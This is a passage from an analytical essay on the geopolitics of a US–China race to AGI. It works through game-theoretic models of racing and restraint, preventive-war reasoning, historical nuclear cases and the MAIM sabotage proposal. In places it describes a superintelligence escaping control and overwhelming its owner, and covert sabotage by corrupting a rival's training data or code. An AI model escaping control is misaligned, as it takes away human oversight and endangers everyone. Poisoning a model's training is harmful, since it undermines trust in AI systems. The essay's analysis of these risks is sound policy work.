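With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether the other waits (66 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by waiting. With a cost of 20, each does better by matching the other, since waiting brings 60 rather than 56 if the other waits, and accelerating brings 40 rather than 24 if the other accelerates. Both can then keep waiting, but if they are already racing, neither will slow down alone.

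Raising B to 60 has a similar effect, because the gain from accelerating falls by half, to 8, which is less than the cost of 10. Several earlier disputes in the debate are about how large B is. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power would stay safe in second place, B is fairly high, whereas a hundredfold income gap like the one Sytsma simulated would make it low. A leader could also raise B deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two falls within certain sizes.

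The term c is an expected cost, so it depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. If accelerating added a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, c would be 20 only if leaders thought the catastrophe was ten times as bad as the winner's payoff was good. Leaders who see a small chance of a disaster they consider about as bad as losing a war would still be in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much trust restraint needs

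The payoffs also imply how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint. Accelerating gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever the rival does, but adds the cost c only if the rival would otherwise have kept both of them safe. If the country thinks the rival will stay at baseline with probability q, it should therefore wait when

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

In both examples where restraint is possible, the country must be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will wait before it chooses to wait itself. In the prisoner's dilemma the formula gives a threshold of 160 per cent, so the country would not wait even if it were certain that its rival would. If c were 160, a 10 per cent chance that the rival was waiting would be enough.

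A leader who expects a huge prize, thinks speed greatly improves the odds of winning it and sees little danger will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who sees more danger will see it as an assurance game, but may still race out of distrust. If an American president needs to be 80 per cent confident that China is holding back before choosing to wait, an intelligence estimate of a 30 per cent chance of a secret Chinese sprint would be reason to accelerate, even if no such sprint existed.

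Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and rewards. If one country thinks c is 20 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried country accelerates regardless. If the more worried country knows this, it accelerates too.

### When the countries choose again and again

Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds. In each round, with probability p, AGI does not arrive, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. Each earns C if both are at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

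Suppose first that each country picks one strategy and keeps to it. Shared caution is then stable if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The further away AGI is, the more these interim returns matter. Abraham and colleagues present this as an opportunity, since restraint is easier if caution brings higher returns in the meantime. But a country that speeds up alone may well earn more, because it releases better products sooner. In the example with a cost of 20, if p is 0.9, shared caution fails if accelerating alone brings in even 0.45 more per round, although the same danger was enough to support it when the countries chose only once.

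Each country can also respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If the interim returns are all equal, this strategy can sustain restraint when c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). The country that accelerates first has a head start for only one round, and with p at 0.9 there is only a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in that round. The cost needed for restraint therefore falls from 16 to 1.6, so restraint is now possible even in the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 10.

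The threat deters cheating only if the other side notices it quickly. If detection took ten rounds, the chance of AGI arriving during the head start would be about 65 per cent, the loss needed to deter cheating would rise to 10.4, and the threat would no longer work. Many proposals for restraint therefore begin with verification.

The model also keeps p the same in every round, whereas governments would presumably think AGI more likely as they got closer to it. If p fell to 0.3, the required cost would be 11.2, and restraint that had lasted for years could fail near the end. A country that foresaw this might break the agreement early, before the other side did. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing p for later work, but its absence is probably the most important gap in the repeated game.

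### Close rivals and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an older model in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

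Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. The formulas give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know about their capabilities.

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
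|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more to winning than cutting corners does. It also falls when teams are less hostile to each other, because they have less to fear from losing. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal.

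Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, but their formulas include an exception. When enmity and µ are both low, the race is safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

Which winners are dangerous depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When all the teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

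These percentages come from a model in which giving up a unit of safety always adds a unit of performance and the team with the highest score is certain to win, so they are not forecasts of an AI disaster.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which luck helps determine the winner. Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives its holder a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and more than 99 per cent when m is 30. When m is low, luck will probably decide the outcome, so there is little reason to cut corners on safety for a small lead. More decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous.

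Public information has two opposing effects. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information makes the race safer than private information does when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that.

During the Cold War, the United States sped up both when the Soviet Union bluffed about a lead and when it proved one. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The Americans could not check the claim, so they feared the worst and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly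 proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

The atomic bomb fits the idea of decisiveness better. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on a project it now expected to succeed.

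These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The missile build-up, for example, added weapons to an arsenal, whereas the model is about the risk that a new technology goes wrong. The cases do show that learning about a rival can calm a government or alarm it.

In a race to AGI, a government's reaction to proof that its rival was close behind would depend on how much it thought a small lead mattered. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of months might be decisive would see proof that China was close behind as a reason to cut corners. The same proof would be much less alarming to someone who expects AI to spread as Ding describes.

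Abraham and colleagues recommend that the United States and China share information, because restraint in their RAND model requires knowing whether a rival is accelerating. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, is about knowing how capable a rival is, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. But an inspector may be unable to learn one of these things without learning the other.

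### "The Manhattan Trap"

The models above treat the prize and the danger as separate quantities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are connected, and that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They criticize Aschenbrenner and the proposals for a new Manhattan Project.

If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival, three dangers follow. One is preventive war, because a rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

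The next danger is that a system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could escape control and overwhelm its owner too. The advantage of being first is likely to be decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. Such a jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a race would draw effort away from that work.

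Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would be dangerous at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign enemies, so they could end the liberal democracy that the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that cooperates alone gets 0. (Their table gives the 2 and the 0 to the wrong players, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

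That threshold is much lower than the 80 per cent in the RAND examples, partly because waiting means different things in the two papers. In RAND's model, both countries still build AGI and one still comes second. For Katzke and Futerman, cooperation means that nobody builds superintelligence, which is enough for a state that only wants to survive.

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only if the danger is large compared with the gain, so it is not enough for the two to be connected. In RAND's terms, if A − B and c both doubled, the trust required would stay the same. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their case depends heavily on states wanting only security. It is much weaker for a leader who wants to dominate others, or who wants the medicines and economic growth that superintelligence might bring. Such a leader might also welcome the concentration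 of power at home.

In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it.

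People who favour racing often reply that a large lead would give the leader time to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival which understood the stakes would accept such a lead only if it were deceived about it or thought it could still win. If it thought it could win, the race would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety. If the rival didn't care about superintelligence, there would be no need to race against it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because Beijing is already racing, but a rival that is indifferent now might change its mind later.

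In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. A game in which both sides choose once, at the same time, leaves out this effect because neither can respond to the other. A Manhattan Project for AGI, publicly announced by the United States to win a race, could start that race, because it would reduce the rival's confidence in American restraint.

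### If the rival is ahead or already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the moment when two countries are about to deploy AGI and finds that even an enormous danger does not deter them. If deployment goes wrong, the leader and the follower suffer the same catastrophe, so the danger does not affect whether a country is better off leading or following.

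For example, suppose that deploying AGI costs 9, that it works safely 90 per cent of the time, and that the follower gets nothing. Each country then prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 10. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than about 121. Tan calls the range from 10 to about 121 the "suicide region", because competition drives countries to deploy even though they expect to lose from it. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 1,121, while the lower limit stays at 10.

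The same reasoning applies in the right-hand column of RAND's payoff table, where c also drops out because the rival is already accelerating. Tan says that his model, unlike RAND's, begins after the race is under way. His result therefore applies to leaders who are certain that their rival will deploy if they don't. If holding back might persuade the rival to hold back too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. So does extra time for safety research, which makes AGI more likely to work safely in Tan's model.

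Even in Tan's model, sharing the prize reduces the incentive to go first. If the follower received 40 per cent of AGI's value, countries would want to go first only if AGI were worth more than 50, and with equal shares they would have no reason to go first. Raising B has the same effect in RAND's model, so a credible promise to share the benefits could help when warnings about the danger do not.

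*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the two countries are equal. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximise safety. A state that pauses can still win later. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The risk depends only on the winner's safety, so a state that pauses while its rival races can still reduce the danger.

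In their harshest case, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. If the two states are equally capable and luck plays little part, the formulas imply that each will join a shared pause when C is above about 1.6, and will pause even alone when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if the other does, which makes the race an assurance game. With twice as much uncertainty about who would win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This is consistent with the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues that less decisive races are safer.

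When one state is clearly ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. The frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, the state that is behind sometimes holds back. When hostility between the two is moderate, or its own capability is low, it takes up a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader.

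Roussel and colleagues argue that states are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a stable pause more likely. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government summits from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration published its plan for winning the race. Public fear changes what a state does only if its leaders share that fear or have to answer to the public, and a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a danger that could arrive later.

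## When a coming shift in power could tempt a state to attack

A government that expects its rival to reach AGI first can race, wait, or try to stop the rival by force. War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, so any theory of preventive attack has to explain why two governments that know this might still fail to settle. The usual explanation is the commitment problem.

### Why nobody believes the promise

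James Fearon set out the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the disputed thing's value. Each can expect 0.4 of that value from war, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon argued that they may still fail to agree on one because each has reason to bluff about its strength, which can lead the other to misjudge it. They may also find a division that suits both today but that one of them will have no reason to respect later.

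A rising state creates a commitment problem. It would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, and may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. He also argued that a prize nobody can divide does not explain war by itself, because two states could always toss a coin for it and avoid the losses of fighting if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

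*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to a United States that is about to get powerful AI well before anyone else. America's rivals would want to know that it would not threaten their survival, but a promise made today is weak for two reasons. First, penalties for breaking it that are large enough to matter now may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and because the same people may want more once dominance is within reach. Even a sincere American government would struggle to prove its sincerity, since an aggressive one would make the same promise and break it later.

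### A worked example

Suppose a state would win a war with probability 0.5 today and 0.2 from next year, after its rival gets AGI. Whoever wins, each side loses 0.1 of the stake by fighting. The state's discount factor is 0.9, so holding the whole stake for this year is worth 0.1 and holding it from next year onwards is worth 0.9.

If the state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole stake. From next year the rival could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it would never leave the declining state more than 0.3. The best available peace is therefore worth

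0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

So the state fights, and the war destroys a fifth of what the two sides were fighting over. A guarantee that the state would get just over a third from next year would have been enough to prevent the war. The rival would gladly promise this share, but it would have no reason to keep its word.

Now suppose that AGI has only a 50 per cent chance of shifting the balance, and that if the shift does not come next year, it never will. Without the shift, the state could keep up to 0.6. It can then expect an average of 0.45 from next year on, which makes peace worth about 0.51, so it waits.

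These figures make peace look more attractive than it may be, because they assume the declining state gets everything that the two sides save by not fighting. A stronger rival might keep some or all of that saving. The table shows how much this matters if the declining state still gets the whole stake in the first year.

| Who gains from avoiding a later war | Peace if the shift is certain | Peace if the shift is 50% likely | Chance of a shift above which the state attacks |
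|---|---|---|---|
| The declining state gains everything | 0.37 | 0.51 | 89% |
| They split the gain evenly | 0.28 | 0.42 | 56% |
| The rival gains everything | 0.19 | 0.33 | 22% |

War is worth 0.40 in every case, so a state that expects a ruthless rival attacks on much weaker evidence than one that expects a generous rival, even if both states agree about what AGI can do.

A small rise in the cost of war can also remove the reason to attack. If fighting cost each side 0.12 instead of 0.10, war would be worth 0.38 and the best peace about 0.39, so the state could wait. If war cost as much as the whole stake, as a nuclear war could, fighting would be worth −0.5, which is worse than handing everything over.

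A limited attack is harder to rule out, because it might not lead to nuclear war. Suppose each side loses 0.05 of the stake from the attack itself, and nuclear war would mean a loss of ten times the stake. Under the most generous peace, attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 0.7 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think a government might accept that risk. They imagine a state that believes it can keep the war limited and attacks American data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, or possibly even tactical nuclear ones. In this example, the state would have to be extremely confident that the war would stay limited.

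### Burdette and Demelash's study

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect the politics of war and peace. A later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

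Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes from the later version:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how effective the various preventive strategies would be;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The last of these includes a rival that never invades but makes excessive demands once it is stronger. In the worked example, the shift is the fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the table's bottom row describes a rival that will demand all it can get. The example leaves out effectiveness because it treats war as a single contest for everything. A real government would also have to consider whether bombing a laboratory or corrupting its software would stop the rival from getting AGI.

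Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons for doubting that either the United States or China would start a preventive war. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme. A government also seems unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks as harmless as running computers.

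The claim about monopolies is more surprising, since the state about to be left behind seems to have more to fear. The four variables may explain it. Before anyone has AGI, a government has to attack based on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and what losing the monopoly would mean. That state may also have better tools for the attack, especially cyber tools, and may expect less damage from retaliation.

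A state that alone has AGI can lose as much from a shift in power as a state that is falling behind. Suppose that AGI gives its owner a 0.8 chance of winning a war, and that this will fall to 0.5 next year when the rival catches up. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking now is worth 0.7, while the best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The difference of 0.06 is twice that in the original example, where the declining state attacked for a gain of 0.03. The state with AGI would attack if it thought the rival more than about 78 per cent likely to catch up, compared with 89 per cent for the state that feared being left behind.

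This reasoning has limits. A monopolist that loses its lead returns to equality, which is much less frightening than subjection, and people often take larger risks to avoid a loss than the average outcome would justify. A leading state can also protect its position by improving its own systems faster. If it believes its lead will grow without an attack, it has no reason to launch one. A monopolist is dangerous when it considers AGI decisive and expects its rival to have it soon.

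### Which beliefs raise the odds

In the passage that Clark quotes, RAND finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come quickly and the first state to get AGI to keep its lead.

A gradual shift in power gives the rival more time to compensate the declining state. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in the worked example took three years instead of one, the rival could offer the whole stake in each of those years. The best available peace would then be worth 0.49 instead of 0.37, well above the 0.40 from fighting. The rival could offer much less, since peace only has to be worth more than 0.40. Slow diffusion therefore makes an attack less likely, even when everyone agrees about where the balance of power will end up.

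Beliefs about how long a lead will last affect each side differently. A laggard that expects to catch up within a few years has less reason to strike now, but the same expectation gives the leader a reason to use its advantage while it lasts. A forecast that the technology will spread can therefore calm Beijing and alarm Washington, or the other way round.

A state's temptation to attack depends as much on what its leaders think a stronger rival would do to them as on how strong that rival would be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered", meaning the end of Communist Party rule or of China's position as a great power. The essay adds that no single threshold determines whether this would happen. It argues that reaching superintelligence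 a week earlier would not give the United States supremacy, and that China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good.

A leader who expected to lose power or die might also see nuclear war as less bad by comparison. If it seemed only twice as bad as losing the stake, instead of ten times as bad, the chance of nuclear war that the leader would accept in a limited attack would rise from about 0.7 to about 3 per cent. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might do so again to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

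Patell and Guest list three doubts that could weaken each of these fears. Rivals may not be sure that AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. If a foreign leader gave each of these propositions a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table. That would still be too low if the leader was certain of losing any later war, which would reduce the thresholds to between 17 and 53 per cent.

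Leaders may not multiply probabilities like this. According to a summary of another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, not knowing what AGI will be like could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date are unclear. The calculation above supports the calmer view only for leaders whose doubts reduce the expected threat, and it will not reassure those who reason from the worst case.

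Private companies can cause this kind of fear too. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. According to that research, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. An American laboratory could therefore frighten Beijing even if Washington had no plan to use its work.

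Secrecy adds to the danger, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Most sudden shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which a rival could deter by threatening war if it saw the decision being made. If the decision is hard to see, a state may hope to finish arming before its rival finds out. The rival, fearing this, may attack without proof, and may attack a country that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AGI project would be harder to recognise than a weapons programme, since it uses much the same chips and buildings as an ordinary AI business.

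### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States once held the kind of monopoly that Burdette and Demelash worry about, and some Americans wanted to keep it by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any state that was not a firm ally before that state became a threat. According to the online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell also favoured striking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Russell usually proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

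The government never adopted the idea, which the essay attributes to the extreme cost. The United States was also in a much weaker military position than its atomic monopoly might suggest. In mid-1947 it had 13 bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon reported that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people. The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe.

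American leaders also did not think they were about to lose their nuclear monopoly. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA was still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. By the time the loss was obvious, it was too late to prevent it. Calls for preventive war then became more public. In an August 1950 speech, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College for offering to destroy the Soviet bomb sites.

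NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because an attack would probably not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender and partly because many Americans would have found the idea morally repugnant. The United States held back even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against expecting a monopolist to attack. That evidence is weaker for an AGI monopolist that believed it could disable its rival quickly and with almost no bloodshed, since no American leader in the 1940s had that option.

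### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

Two governments considered attacking China at different times. One was the United States, where President Kennedy was deeply worried by the prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb. In July 1963 he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by forces from Taiwan.

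In studies written in 1963 and 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to have limited military effects because American nuclear forces would remain far superior. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, though they left room for action if war with China broke out for other reasons. They also agreed to approach Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

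The test also exposed a flaw in the plans. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a reactor, but it used uranium enriched at a plant they did not think was ready. Bombing the reactor would have left that plant intact.

After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. American officials discouraged the idea. China's leaders feared an attack, put their forces on alert and dispersed from Beijing. Border talks began in October. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

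By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few reliable ways to deliver one to Moscow. This weak deterrent did not stop the Soviet Union from considering or threatening an attack, but even a small chance of retaliation against a Soviet city made attacking harder to justify. Today's China, with hundreds of warheads, is a much more dangerous target, for the reasons Fearon gives in Kreps and colleagues.

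The American decision in 1964 depended on a judgment that the coming shift in power was tolerable. Robert Johnson could make that judgment because nuclear weapons were nearly twenty years old and officials understood roughly what a few of them could do. An analyst in the same job today would have no such experience with AGI and would have to argue from theory against colleagues who expected it to be decisive.

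### Israel's attack on Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and Israel lost no aircraft. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States delayed some aircraft deliveries to Israel, but the penalties were brief.

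All four of Burdette and Demelash's variables favoured an attack. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, considered an Iraqi bomb a threat to his country's existence. The programme seemed to depend on one reactor, which Iraq could not easily replace because France had supplied it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. The two countries had formally been at war since 1948, and Begin did not expect Iraq's intentions to improve. Waiting would also have made an attack more dangerous, because bombing the reactor once it was running might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

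Whether the attack worked is still disputed. It removed one possible source of plutonium, and Iraq was never able to rebuild the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at several hidden sites. Former participants estimate that the programme grew from about 400 staff to about 7,000. Foreign governments learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

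Israel may still have gained from the delay, since the 1991 war ended Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb. But that war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody in 1981 could have foreseen. A state whose attack only delays a rival's programme is relying on some later event to end it.

### Why data centres are not reactors

An AGI project offers an attacker some obvious targets. If progress depends on training very large models, the leading developers need enormous data centres, which are easy to find because of their size and electricity demand. RAND's advice to disperse and harden such sites, which Clark quotes, makes little sense unless a few buildings could be essential. Frelinger and Mueller likewise recommend making the AI industry more resilient, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing deterrence on how easy sabotage would be.

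A data centre can be bombed, as the Osirak reactor was, but a developer can keep copies of a trained model at several sites. Plutonium, by contrast, has to be physically stored somewhere, and making more takes years. After an attack, the developer could run a copy of the model on surviving or rented computers, though perhaps with fewer chips. An attacker would therefore need to strike before the decisive training run finished, or destroy so much computing power that the model could do little.

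A strike that only delays the shift is worth much less than one that prevents it. In the worked example, the declining state loses 0.3 of the stake from next year onwards, which is worth 0.27 today. An attack that was certain to prevent the shift permanently would be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.27. An attack that was certain to delay the shift by three years, but no longer, would be worth about 0.07. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of causing that delay, it would be worth less than 0.04. That is below the cost of 0.05 assumed earlier for a limited attack, so the state would do better not to attack.

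The knowledge needed to build AGI is also spread among thousands of people in competing companies, who publish some of their methods and often change jobs. Iraq's nuclear program, by contrast, relied on a small group of specialists. One of them, the Egyptian physicist Yahya el-Mashad, was killed in a Paris hotel in 1980, and many people suspected Israel. Losing a few leading AGI researchers would slow one laboratory but would probably not stop a country.

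Chip factories are a closer match for the reactor. They are few, they take years to replace, and many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. But destroying Taiwan's factories would not affect chips already delivered. If the United States had more of these chips than China, the attack might preserve the American lead and deny China the means to catch up. China would have more reason to strike if it could still make its own chips, or if it also wanted the island for other reasons.

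Unlike Iraq's enemies in 1981, an attacker could secretly corrupt training data or alter code and hope that the rival would blame its own engineers. Such an attack would cost less than bombing and carry less risk of war, but the attacker might never find out whether it had worked. If it failed, the rival would continue behind better defences. If the rival discovered it, the search for other intrusions could make both governments think that an attack was already under way.

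Timing is probably the largest difference. Begin could argue for bombing the reactor before it started operating, and everyone could see that it had not yet started. AGI has no comparable moment. *Against racing to AGI* notes that its dangers, which include preventive war, could arise at several stages, some long after the first AGI exists. A cautious leader would want strong evidence before attacking a nuclear power. The strongest evidence would be a working system, but by then the rival would probably have copied it.

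## Proposals to keep the race from ending in an attack

A government that fears a rival's AGI project may have to decide whether to attack before it can be sure that the project is dangerous. Several American researchers have proposed ways to keep that fear from ending in war. They disagree mainly over whether AGI projects should be easy or hard to attack. Nobody may dare to race for dominance if the projects are easy to attack, but making them hard to attack may remove the temptation to try.

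### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal would keep AI projects vulnerable to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

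They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else, so no great power would wait to find out which would happen. They also think that sabotage is fairly easy, because laboratories are badly protected and the largest data centres are too big to shelter. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

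Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of possible actions that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical strikes come next, though they think these are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

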